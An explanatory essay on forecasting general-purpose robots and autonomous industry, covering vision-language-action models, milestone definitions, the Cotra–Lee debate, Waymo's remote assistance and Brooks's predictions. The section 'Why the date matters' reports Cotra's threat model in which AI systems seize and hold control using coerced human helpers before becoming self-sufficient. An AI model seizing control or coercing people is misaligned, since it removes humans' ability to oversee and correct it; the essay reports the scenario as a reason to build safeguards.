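# Forecasting when general-purpose robots and autonomous industry will arrive

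## What is being forecast, and how far apart the dates are

A general-purpose robot is a machine that can do many different physical tasks, including ones new to it, without engineers redesigning or reprogramming it each time. Autonomous industry means factories, mines, power plants and transport that keep producing without human work, physical or mental. Neither exists today. Forecasts of their arrival range from the early 2030s to the second half of the century, and some forecasters allow that they may never arrive. The forecasts differ partly because people disagree about the machines, and partly because they are dating different events that they all call the arrival of robots.

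### From the programmed arm to autonomous industry

Factories have used robots for decades. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which compiles the yearly statistics, follows an international standard that defines an industrial robot as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". "Multipurpose" here means that the arm can do different jobs, but only if somebody adapts it to each one. Typically an engineer sets the movements in advance and the parts arrive in the same position every time. The arm is quick and accurate as long as nothing changes.

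Small factories where things do change are one place where makers of humanoid robots hope to sell. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a workshop run by ZhaoFeng, a Chinese maker of wheel hub bearings, where humanoids load parts into machines. A fixed arm can finish a cycle in as little as 10 seconds and a skilled worker loads a part in about 15, while the humanoids take 35 to 40. Their advantage is that production lines in smaller firms switch products often, and a conventional arm cannot simply carry on after a tool change. Even so, the ZhaoFeng robots needed about 15,000 practice grasps before they could hold the parts steadily. They have a human shape and more flexibility than an arm, yet engineers still fitted them to the job, so they fall short of the definition above. (Nor does a general-purpose robot have to look like a person. Four arms on a cart would qualify if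 they could do the work.)

Autonomous industry involves far more than a good robot. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group labels a rough note, argues that a single robot probably could not copy itself, but a whole array of factories could, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra (2026) describes one such chain, the one that produces AI. Robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings to house the chips and power sources to run them, while repairing everything already built.

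### How a robot model turns images into movements

Much of the recent optimism rests on one kind of software, the vision-language-action model. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works in and around this field.

Developers begin with a vision-language model, a neural network that has already learned from web images and text how to answer questions about a picture. People then steer robots by remote control through a task, folding a towel for instance, while a computer records the camera images, the positions of the joints and the commands sent to the motors. Each recording gets a written instruction. Training adjusts the network until, for any moment in the recordings, it gives high probability to the movements that the human operator made next. In symbols, the network estimates

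P(A | I, L, q)

where I stands for the camera images, L for the instruction in ordinary language, q for the robot's own joint positions, and A for a short run of future movements. The robot carries out that run, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle starts again. Developers have the network predict a run of movements, because a large model computes only a few times a second and motors need commands tens of times a second.

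The recordings are the expensive part. Kadam and Parsa report that one 2024 model used about 10,000 hours of robot data and a 2026 model used about 20,000. Developers now add video of people doing chores. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), describes another way to save. Their company, Physical Intelligence, also trains on clumsy and failed attempts, with labels for speed, for mistakes and for quality on a scale of 1 to 5. When the robot is in use, the operator can then ask for a fast, high-quality attempt without mistakes.

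Developers hope that a model trained this way will recombine what it has learned, as language models do. Ai and colleagues concede that earlier robot models mostly could not do this, and often struggled even with instructions from their own training. They report that their model folded a T-shirt on a robot for which the training data included no laundry folding. The developer ran this test itself, and Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene.

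### Four events with one name

The T-shirt is an example of a laboratory demonstration, in which a robot does a task under conditions its developer chose. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes another from Google DeepMind, in which a humanoid walks to a table, picks up a watering can and places it in a bin on a low shelf. A demonstration proves that a robot can do a task but gives little evidence of how often it succeeds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports a success rate published by the robot company Figure. Figure's humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. That is a large gain, but the robots still failed in 44% of trials, which is too often for paid cleaning work.

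In a paid service, customers pay for the work. This can come long after a demonstration because, as Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* puts it, doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years. A paid service can also stay limited in reach. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an exchange with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls visiting Starship, whose wheeled boxes deliver lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. He wrote then that the boxes seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company is far bigger, but they still aren't. Lee isn't sure exactly why, though he suspects repairs, human upkeep and thin margins.

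Mass deployment means that robots do a large share of some kind of work. Sales figures are a poor guide to it. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of LinkerBot, that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide last year but only a few thousand are working. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment. The *Ledger* is an investors' blog, so it should be used with care.

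The last milestone is an economy whose output no longer depends on how many people are available to work. Mass deployment of robots could happen without this change. Lee expects robots to take over 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine or fixing it when it breaks. Such an economy could grow very rich and still stop within weeks without human workers.

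Forecasts with near dates are usually about narrower events. TechRadar's *Xpeng’s ‘human-like’ robot will hit homes in ‘one to two years’* reports the carmaker's claim about a first use for household chores. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that a robot able to assemble other robots like itself is less than two years away. Assembly does not include making the motors, chips and batteries. Both claims could come true on time without contradicting a forecast that autonomous industry is fifty years away.

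### Reading a probability with a date on it

Careful forecasters give a probability for each of several dates, since a single year doesn't show how unsure they are. For example, someone forecasting when robots will clean most hotel rooms in a country would estimate how likely that is to happen by each date.

| By the end of | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2035 | 30% |
| 2040 | 50% |
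| 2060 | 75% |
| Ever | 85% |

Cumulative probability is the chance that the event has happened by a given date, so it never falls over time. Subtracting one row from the next gives the chance that the event happens in the years between, which is 20% for 2036 to 2040. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, here 2040. It is not the forecaster's "predicted year", and this forecast gives a one in four chance that the event happens after 2060 or never. Other percentiles work the same way, so the 10th percentile is 2030. This forecast has no 90th percentile because the cumulative probability stops at 85%, and the remaining 15% is the chance that the event never happens.

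### Two forecasts, four decades apart

Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She and Lee argue in Asterisk about self-sufficient AI, her term for AI systems and machines that could maintain and multiply themselves if all humans were gone. This is a demanding form of the fourth event. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to arrive within 10 years, and she added in Planned Obsolescence that it might arrive within five. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance that it arrives within 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never arrives at 10 to 20%.

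The two forecasts are further apart than their medians suggest. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance within ten years would mean almost 7% a year, while Lee's 10% over twenty years would mean about 0.5% a year. Neither forecaster believes the chance is constant, and Lee's numbers require his to rise to roughly 2% a year between years 20 and 50. His median is also slightly ambiguous. It gives a 50% chance by year 50 if it covers every possible future, but between 40% and 45% if he meant only the futures in which the event happens.

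They disagree mainly about robot bodies, and much less about how clever AI will become. Cotra recalls in the exchange that Lee had said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. She leans towards blaming bad brains, rather than bad bodies, for today's humanoids being of so little use. If she is right, better software could make existing designs useful, and manufacturers already build thousands of robots a year. She also expects the automation of physical tasks to follow the same pattern as that of mental ones. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess one at a time, with special methods, but AI learned to code, converse and write essays at around the same time, once developers trained models on very broad data. There is also money in automating physical work, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can supply.

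Lee replies that a robot workforce would come long after the first prototype. The prototype he imagines costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days, whereas a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. Even starting from a working prototype with human abilities, he would allow 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion affordable robots. He adds that many awkward jobs are in scattered places, such as a mine in Chile, a telephone pole or a crawl space under a house, and a robot that does 99% of each job still needs a person there. He also argues that textbooks aren't enough to run a chip plant, because thousands of workers know settings and tricks that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable system could work out the rest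 by trial and error.

Neither of them derives the numbers from a model. Lee calls his view a strong intuition from years of reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots, which had to win over the public and, in the case of cars, regulators. Cotra points out in her post that the AI industry is not a heavily regulated consumer business and is already automating itself as fast as it can. Her reply is fair for chip design but weaker for the mines and power lines further up the supply chain, where, as her interviewer Clara Collier put to her, there is less incentive to automate every last task.

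Cotra's "more likely than not" covers more than humanoid robots. She also counts a second route, in which AI systems far more intelligent than people invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She does not think anyone can establish that the probability of this route is very low. Evidence that robot hands will stay clumsy until 2040 would therefore address only part of her forecast.

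### Why the date matters

Cotra chose her milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI system that killed every human while it still depended on them for electricity and spare parts would destroy itself too, so self-sufficiency has to come before deliberate extinction. But she thinks AI systems could plausibly seize and hold control while still needing people for key physical tasks, and she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place. She would therefore also like to track how many humans the AI supply chain needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough to keep it running.

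The speed of growth matters as well as the starting date. Forethought argues that if robot factories multiply quickly, the leading country could gain a decisive military advantage. It tentatively estimates that, with today's physical technology and abundant AI to direct the machines, the number of robots might double in about a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. Over a decade, doubling every six years would multiply the number of robots by about three, and doubling every year would multiply it by about a thousand.

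Electricity grid planners would need very different plans for the two paces. Robots and the factories that build them need power, and a utility must commit to lines and generating plants years before the demand appears. At the slower pace it can treat robots as one more industrial customer, but at the faster pace the energy supply would also have to multiply, or the doubling would stop.

Labour planners face the same problem over the length of a career. An eighteen-year-old who starts training as an electrician this year will be 28 at the end of Cotra's ten years and 68 at Lee's median. On either view, most effects on jobs would come well before full autonomy, and they would come unevenly. City News Service reports that humanoids in Chinese car production already load and sort parts but are not expected to take on welding, painting or wiring for at least another eight years. Training programmes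 need separate dates for tasks like these rather than a single date for "robots".

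## Defining the milestone by date or by condition

The wording of a question can change a forecast as much as new evidence about robots. In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra warns that a different definition can easily double or triple the median for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. A forecaster therefore has to define the milestone exactly before estimating when it will arrive.

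Published milestones for robots and industry come in roughly two kinds. A chronological milestone is a stated event with a calendar date, for example that manufacturers will have built one million humanoids by 2032. A structural milestone is a condition of the production system, defined by what can run without what. An economy that can run without workers is one, and its date is a separate question. (Neither name is an established term. They are labels of convenience for sorting forecasts that other people have made.)

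### From a condition to a date, and back

Milestones defined by date are easy to score. If someone forecasts a million humanoid robots by the end of 2032, a count at that date shows whether they were right. Such milestones suit people who must commit money by a certain year, like grid planners. But the forecast can come true for an irrelevant reason, for example if all million robots greet customers in shopping centres.

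A structural milestone is closer to what people want to know, but it usually describes what could happen under conditions nobody will create, such as removing every human to see whether the machines carry on. Cotra points out that nobody would hand AI research over to AI systems as soon as they could just barely manage it, so that moment would probably pass unnoticed. In her Planned Obsolescence post on self-sufficient AI, she also expects a period when people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and it isn't clear how replaceable they are.

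To put a date on a condition, the forecaster replaces "could" with a test that somebody can observe, or at least picture clearly. The forecaster then sets thresholds and gives a cumulative probability for each of several deadlines. For her test, Cotra imagines that a plague kills everyone in the first quarter of 2036, and she thinks the AI systems left behind could probably survive and keep growing for centuries. Nobody will ever score that forecast, but it is precise enough for Lee to disagree with.

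A forecaster can also start with a dated event and ask what it would be evidence of. Cotra and Lee discuss this when their interviewer asks what they will watch over the next few years. Lee would take rapid growth in the number of humanoids as a sign that he is wrong, even if their hands were poor, because cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs. But he would look especially at cost and ease of repair, and he thinks a million humanoids still working after a year would be a much better milestone than a million built.

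### How much can run without people

Self-sufficient AI is the most demanding of the published conditions, because the AI systems would have to keep multiplying until they approached hard physical limits. According to Cotra, this includes finding new raw materials when the old ones run short, coping with pollution from their own industry, and preparing for geomagnetic storms. A population of machines that could keep running for five years on stored spare parts would not meet the condition.

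She also suggests weaker versions, and thinks at least one of them will matter more for policy. In one, the AI population depends on a thousand unskilled people who wear head cameras and earpieces and do what the AI tells them. Lee thinks it would need something more like tens of millions of people. But he believes that with enough willing people, such a society could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything cost-effectively.

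Cotra's later post gives three thresholds that apply to any sector. She defines them in words, but symbols make it easier to see how they are related. Let Y(H, M) be a sector's output when people and machines both work, Y(H, 0) the output of people alone, and Y(0, M) the output of machines alone. The loss from removing the people is

L_H = 1 − Y(0, M) / Y(H, M)

and the loss from removing the machines is

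L_M = 1 − Y(H, 0) / Y(H, M)

A sector reaches adequacy when L_H first drops below 100%, meaning machines alone can produce at least some output. It reaches parity when L_M exceeds L_H, and supremacy when L_H turns negative, meaning output rises if the people leave. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner adds cost without improving the computer's play.

Farming shows why the two losses don't have to add up to 100%. If nobody could do farm work, today's tractors and combine harvesters would stand still, so L_H is 100%. If farmers had to give up their machines and work like medieval peasants, Cotra guesses that yields would fall by well over 90%. By that guess, the losses add up to more than 190%. This is possible because a tractor multiplies what its driver can do, so the same tonne of wheat is lost whether the driver or the tractor disappears. The losses add up to 100%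 only when Y(H, M) = Y(H, 0) + Y(0, M), as if people worked one field by hand and machines worked another by themselves.

Both losses have the same denominator, so parity means that machines alone would produce more than people alone. Parity is easy to reach in farming because people alone would bring in less than a tenth of today's harvest. Machines that could bring in a tenth unaided would reach parity soon after adequacy. The gap between adequacy and parity should be wider in AI research, because people were doing it without AI agents only a few years ago.

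Cotra applies the thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which gives six milestones. She defines AI production as the whole supply chain that makes and runs AI systems, from power plants to chips. She expects AI research to reach adequacy in the next couple of years and wouldn't be totally shocked if it already had. Parity might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. By then, she argues, AI systems could learn physical skills from far less data, and automating AI production would mainly require making and installing enough machines. Most of Lee's objections concern making and installing those machines. Production adequacy would come close to bare self-sufficiency, and Cotra says production supremacy would be well past it.

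Forethought defines its stages by who directs physical work and who carries it out. In the first stage, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work while an AI watches through their phones and tells each of them what to do next. Forethought expects this stage to come first because it needs no better robots. In the second, fully autonomous robot factories, AI-directed robots replace the workers and can build more robots without them. In the third, nanotechnology, very small machines do the building, and growth can speed up again because small objects are quicker to make. Forethought offers these stages only as a rough sketch and expects people to drop out of production gradually. To date the robot factories, a forecaster would therefore have to add a threshold, such as the share of physical working hours that people still put in.

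*Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025), written for the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, classifies the robots themselves by commercial viability. A robot must do a kind of task reliably, and then fast enough to justify its price.

| Level | What the robot can do | Use in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repeat scripted movements in a fixed setting | Standard in car and electronics factories |
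| 1 | Recognise, pick up and sort items | Parcel centres and a growing number of warehouses |
| 2 | Find its way around open, changing sites | Early production use, mostly for inspection |
| 3 | Do basic manual tasks where mistakes are not critical | Early pilots in kitchens, laundromats, factories and logistics |
| 4 | Do delicate tasks that depend on force, such as finding a phone in a pocket | Research only |

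These levels are a poor guide to whether a factory can run without people, since a factory full of Level 0 robots can come quite close, while a Level 4 robot could always work beside people. A representative of the robot maker FANUC described a plant in Japan where robots build a robot every 80 seconds. The plant needs no lights, and the robots change their own tools, though they schedule pauses for a human to repair them. In most other plants, the robots have to stop when the staff go to lunch. Knuhtsen and colleagues still put the FANUC plant at Level 0, because engineers scripted every movement and arranged everything around the machines.

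### Writing a question that somebody can resolve

A forecasting question about robots needs to specify the tasks, success rate, speed, cost, duration, place, allowed human help and judge.

Leaving out hard items raises a robot's success rate, so a milestone based on that rate has to specify the tasks first. For warehouse robots between 2015 and 2022, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, a quarter of Amazon's catalogue was on a list of items the robots were not to pick up. The success rate needed also depends on the job. For mixed online orders, 99% was often too low, because a failed pick could stop the line for about six minutes. For parcels, 95% was enough, since the robot could usually try again, and at 550 attempts an hour it still sorted about 520. Speed and cost matter separately from the success rate. On the mixed orders, by their estimate, it took 11 robots to match 9 people, and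 each pick cost more than a person's for the first three and a half years.

Duration matters because a robot that breaks down every few days, like Lee's imagined prototype, would still pass any test that lasted an afternoon. Place matters too, because "driverless taxis in a US city" and "driverless taxis wherever a human taxi would go" are different questions with very different dates. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo, Google's sister company for driverless taxis, has put cars in 15 US cities, where they keep meeting situations they have no script for. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, adds that Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

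Someone other than the robot's maker should judge whether the milestone has been met, and the question should name the records they will use. It also helps to ask when robots will have done paid work for several months, not only when they will first succeed, because a company can more easily stage a single success for publicity.

### Is a Waymo car driverless?

Human help is the hardest item on the list to settle, because customers don't see it. Waymo launched rides with nobody at the wheel in 2020. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, doesn't quite agree that the self-driving taxi has arrived, though most people would say it has. He recalls that a "self driving car" once meant a car that families would own, with no driver on board and no remote driver. Now people use the phrase for a taxi service.

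Brooks counts three groups of people who support Waymo's cars. Customer agents take calls from passengers. Other staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, or to turn left when it is stuck trying to turn right. Gig workers earn around $20 to go and shut a door that a passenger left open. Brooks has a stake here, because his own company sells warehouse robots that he says work without remote staff. But Waymo openly describes its remote agents, and the disagreement is about what their help means.

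Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) distinguishes advising a car from driving it. The car asks for information, a remote agent replies, and the car can reject the reply. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. That staffing amounts to about 11,760 working hours a week. Spread over more than 400,000 weekly rides, it comes to less than two minutes per ride, including the time agents spend waiting for requests, compared with the entire ride for a taxi driver.

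However, an average is a poor guide to bad days. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests piled up and stationary Waymos blocked junctions. Brooks concludes that the company did not have enough people on duty. Since slow replies left cars standing in the road, those cars needed the human advice to keep going.

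Outsiders don't know how often people step in. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports that all seven companies the senator asked, including Waymo, refused to give the number. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), from the driverless truck company Aurora, states only that the frequency "varies". Waymo argues in its letter, which the senator's office published together with Interiano's, that the raw number of requests is not material because the cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a fair point about requests, but the senator had also asked what proportion of them changed the car's driving plan, and Waymo didn't give that figure either. In one case described in the senator's report, federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information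 from a remote agent.

The cars also need a lot of physical help. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* (2026) reports that each of Waymo's depots has about 70 workers, who park, charge, fix and clean the cars. That is about as many people as Waymo has on remote duty at any time.

Waymo meets the milestone if "driverless" means that nobody sits at the wheel and, by its own account, if it means that nobody drives the car remotely. It does not meet the milestone if the word means that nobody advises the car, and it is far from running a taxi service without human labour. Even Brooks has relaxed his definition. In scoring his forecast that driverless taxis would reach 50 big US cities "no earlier than" 2028, he now accepts services with remote helpers, though he still rejects any with a safety driver in a front seat.

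A question writer can avoid most of this argument by setting a limit on the intervention rate, which is how often a person must step in, per hour or per task. Brooks expects this rate to decide whether driverless taxis make money. The limit should apply to the worst day as well as the average, and the operator should have to publish both rates.

### Whether deployment belongs in the definition

Waymo introduced its confirmation requests out of caution, when it had few cars on the road. Its cars may well have been able to do more alone than the company let them do. A milestone can depend on what machines can do or on what they actually do, and the two dates can be years apart.

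Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI depends on both what AI systems can do and what they already do. Suppose AI systems could build and maintain power plants with robots, but people still did this work. If everyone then died, the AI systems might not get the robots they needed in time, so they would not count as self-sufficient.

She considers this an advantage. Once AI can handle every step of its own production, she expects AI companies, chip plants and equipment makers to race to automate because it will be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Older AI systems will already be in use throughout the supply chain, so newer ones should be quick to deploy, and an AI company can take over the work of any supplier that is slow. Anyone who expects a much longer delay has a real disagreement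 with her about the future, which she wants the milestone to reveal.

Lee questions the incentive to run a chip plant without people. Doing so would save thousands of salaries, but he isn't sure the plant would run much faster, and he suspects most of the routine tasks are already automated. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more plants, because AI chips are in short supply.

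In another debate with Cotra, Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that AI can learn to handle rare and awkward cases, but will often have to do so inside real organisations doing real work. If so, part of the capability comes only after deployment, and the delay could be much longer than two years. This counts against Cotra's dates but supports her definition, because it makes little sense to ask when robots will be "capable" of running a mine if they can only become capable by working in one.

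*What will be left for us to work on?* separates four steps: better AI models, products that make them useful, early adoption, and the reorganisation of work around them. In software, for example, early users mostly let AI write code casually and only later worked out more disciplined methods. If a forecast gives one date for all four steps and the date passes, nobody can tell which step was slow. A sensible compromise is to keep deployment in the milestone but estimate each step separately.

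### An example: a robot factory with nobody in it

Suppose a cluster of plants makes robots and their main parts. The milestone is that the cluster runs for a year at half its normal output with nobody doing physical work on site. No such cluster exists, and every number and rule in the table is an assumption.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tasks | All physical work on site, including repairs, cleaning and moving goods. The main parts are motors, gearboxes, batteries, sensors and frames |
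| Success rate | Finished robots pass the same inspection as before |
| Speed | At least half the output of the previous twelve months, when staff were present |
| Cost | No limit, but the owner publishes it |
| Duration | 365 days in a row |
| Place | One cluster anywhere in the world. Chips, raw materials and electricity may come from outside |
| Human help | Nobody works by hand on site or steers a machine from elsewhere. Remote advice is allowed, and the owner publishes the hours |
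| Judge | An independent auditor who can see the gate records, the payroll and the network logs |

The rule against remote operation matters most. Without it, an owner could meet the condition by sending the workers home and having them operate the same robots through headsets. FANUC's dark plant would not meet the condition, because people come in to repair it. A year is long enough for parts to wear out, so that the robots must replace them. Half of normal output is as arbitrary as any other threshold (Cotra says the same of the 25% in one of her own definitions), but it excludes a cluster that makes only one robot a month.

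In Cotra's terms, the physical work of this cluster would be past adequacy. It would also be past parity, since people without machines could make hardly any robots, but it would not have reached supremacy, because bringing the staff back would raise output. The cluster would still fall far short of self-sufficient AI or autonomous industry, since people may still do its planning and run the power stations and chip plants that supply it.

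Four conditions have to hold in the same place for the same year:

- Skill: the robots can do every physical task on site reliably, including the ones that nobody planned for.
- Energy and repair: the cluster has power all year, and the robots keep themselves and the other machines working.
- Permission: the authorities, the insurers and the owner all allow the cluster to run empty.
- Enough installed robots: there are enough working machines on site to do all of this at half of normal output.

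Skill is mostly a matter of capability, while permission and the number of robots are matters of deployment. Energy and repair involve both.

A forecaster could turn the condition into a dated question by asking whether any cluster will complete such a run by the end of 2040 (again an assumed date). The last people would then have to leave by the start of January 2040. Clusters could also become able to complete the run years before one does. An owner who can get full output with a few people on site loses half of it by sending them home, and may never see a reason to try. The owner's consent therefore belongs under permission, and a forecaster who is sure that the robots are good enough still has to ask who would want to run the test.

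## Starting from how long earlier machines took

Nobody has run a robot factory without people for a year, so there is no direct record of how long it takes to reach that point. There are records of how long earlier machines took to go from a public demonstration to a working business. A forecaster can use these past cases as a reference class, a set similar enough to the present case to supply a first estimate, before looking closely at robot hands or power supplies. This helps correct a mistake that Brooks (2018) had often noticed and describes in *My Dated Predictions*. People underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after the first proof that it works.

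### Choosing the cases

It is best to choose which earlier machines to use as cases before looking up how long they took, because the ones that come to mind otherwise tend to support a hunch. The cases should share whatever features seem likely to cause delay. The machines in a robot factory move heavy things, meet situations nobody planned for and wear out. Self-driving cars and delivery robots share those features, so they are better cases than a chess program.

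For each case, the forecaster then writes down the dates of the first convincing demonstration, the first paid service that runs without a person at the controls, and use at scale. The forecaster must define "scale" with a number, such as a tenth of all taxi rides, and can then calculate the delays between these dates.

The estimate must also include projects that failed. A cancelled project has no delay to average, but it still counts as one that did not reach service in the years it lasted. If four projects out of ten reach paid service, the median project never does, no matter how quickly those four got there.

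The forecaster should adjust for what is different now only after estimating from how long earlier machines took, and it helps to write that estimate down first. Something is always different, so it is easy to adjust until the earlier machines no longer affect the forecast.

### Self-driving cars since 1987

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, Brooks recalls hearing a talk in 1987 by the engineer Ernst Dickmanns about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. Most of the dates below come from that essay.

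| Year | Event | Years since the Munich drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | A car drives itself on a freeway near Munich | 0 |
| 2007 | The DARPA Urban Challenge, a US military research agency's contest for robot cars in mock city traffic, persuades many people that such cars are practical | 20 |
| 2012 | Google's prototype takes Brooks onto a Californian freeway and back to the office | 25 |
| 2020 | Waymo launches rides with nobody at the wheel | 33 |
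| 2026 | Waymo has about 4,000 cars | 39 |

The delay from demonstration to driverless service was 33 years counting from the Munich car, 13 years from the 2007 demonstration and 8 years from the 2012 prototype. No starting point is neutral, because the Munich car showed that a computer could steer on a freeway, while the 2012 prototype could already make an ordinary trip in traffic. Today's general-purpose robots fail in almost half of their trials in unfamiliar homes, so they look closer to the 2007 demonstration than to the 2012 prototype, though that is a matter of judgement.

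Scale has not arrived yet. UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027*, relaying reports by InsideEVs and Semafor, puts the fleet at about 4,000 cars in October 2026. For September 2026 it gives 15 cities, whereas Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, gives 14. The number of cities is a poor measure anyway. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, passes on a breakdown by Bloomberg with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, and only dozens in Denver and San Antonio. (Brooks writes that Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco alone, which looks like the figure for the whole country.)

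But Waymo's fleet, which had 1,500 cars in May 2025, has been doubling about once a year. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that weekly paid rides rose from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026. The reported plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 would require the fleet to double every six months.

Waymo has also had problems. Hubbard (2026) finds in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo’s cars now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways and the company stopped freeway rides everywhere, according to *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега.

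Waymo has also outlasted several other driverless-vehicle projects. Its rival Cruise launched a commercial service in San Francisco in 2022. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise took its fleet off the streets after its handling of an accident in autumn 2023. Its owner, General Motors, closed it down in December 2024. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, put Cruise's fleet at about 32 cars and its losses at $5 million a day. He also records that Ford and Volkswagen shut their joint venture Argo after spending $3.6 billion, and that Amazon gave up a project to deliver parcels with driverless vehicles.

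How much these failures matter depends on the question. Someone who invested in a single driverless-car company in 2017 would probably have lost the money, but driverless taxis still arrived because that took only one successful company. The invented milestone, a robot factory with nobody in it, also needs only one success anywhere in the world, so it could be reached even if most attempts fail.

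### Lunch on wheels

Starship's pavement robots are a useful case because the usual explanation for delay, that a major breakthrough is still needed, doesn't seem to apply. Lee doesn't think the company needed one after he first saw the robots, at least in hardware. Launching a paid service was therefore easier than expanding it, which has been slow.

Food delivery robots still need people. Brooks counts at least three for every delivery: someone to load the robot, the customer who unloads it, and a remote operator who can take over if there is a problem.

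However, one company that delivers lunch is weak evidence about heavy industry. As Collier told Lee, there is much more money in automating a chip plant. The case shows that a working robot can spread slowly for reasons unrelated to its abilities, but it gives little idea of how slowly a more profitable robot would spread.

### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks thinks people make bad predictions because they jump between four different speeds. New research ideas take ten to twenty years to become solid laboratory demonstrations, and some take much longer, while hype takes months. He recalls that in mid-2025 no bus in San Francisco carried an advertisement for AI agents, and a year later it was hard to find an AI advertisement about anything else.

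The third speed is that of deployment at scale. Software typically needs 20 years or more, even though copies cost nothing. Linux, a free operating system, dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Hardware takes longer because somebody has to build the factories, supply chains and customer support. The last speed is that of reshaping an economy. Domestic electricity, air travel and shipping containers took more than 50 years of continuous use at scale to do this. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks also gives a personal example. He contributed an idea 40 years ago to a field that now matters for drones and farm robots, and the idea took 30 years to start becoming practical.

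These are the impressions of one person who has worked in the field for fifty years, based on examples he chose himself rather than a survey. He says one of them surprised him. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket had flown 46 times by the start of 2018 and 582 times eight years later. He calculates this as growth of 38% a year, which he calls very high for any complex technology. Waymo's fleet has recently been growing faster, although from a small base and for less than two years.

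A reader asked under the essay whether the cycles might be getting shorter. Brooks replied that this was the "this time is different" mistake, which everyone in his examples had also made. He is right that people say it every time, but their past errors don't prove that nothing has changed. The only way to find out is to compare the delays.

The time scales are most useful for matching a delay to a milestone. Autonomous industry would reshape the economy, so anyone who accepts Brooks's history should expect it to take more than 50 years from the time robots are in wide use. That delay doesn't apply to a single factory with no human workers, which could be built before robots are in wide use, once a research result has become reliable and there are enough robots for one site.

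### How Brooks marks his own predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his predictions, "NET 2028" means no earlier than 2028, "BY 2031" means by the end of 2031, and "NIML" ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050.

He colours a NET date green if the event has not happened when that year arrives, and red if it happened sooner. He colours a BY date green if the event happens in time and blue if it doesn't. He later added a paler blue for NET dates that were technically right but far too early.

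A NET date proves too pessimistic if the robot arrives before it, but it can't show that he was too optimistic. Only a BY date can do that, and nearly all his robot predictions are NET dates. They are marked green whether the robot arrives a year late or a century late, so a long run of green is little evidence of when robots will come. Only a pair of dates gives a window, as with his forecast that dexterous robot hands will be generally available between 2030 and 2040.

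In July 2026 he closed two robot predictions eighteen months early, both dated "no earlier than 2028". One was for a robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed. The other was for a robot that carries a parcel the last ten yards from the van into the house. He saw no plausible demonstration of either, so he is very likely right, but a stricter judge would have waited for the date. That leaves 19 predictions open, including five marked "not in my lifetime".

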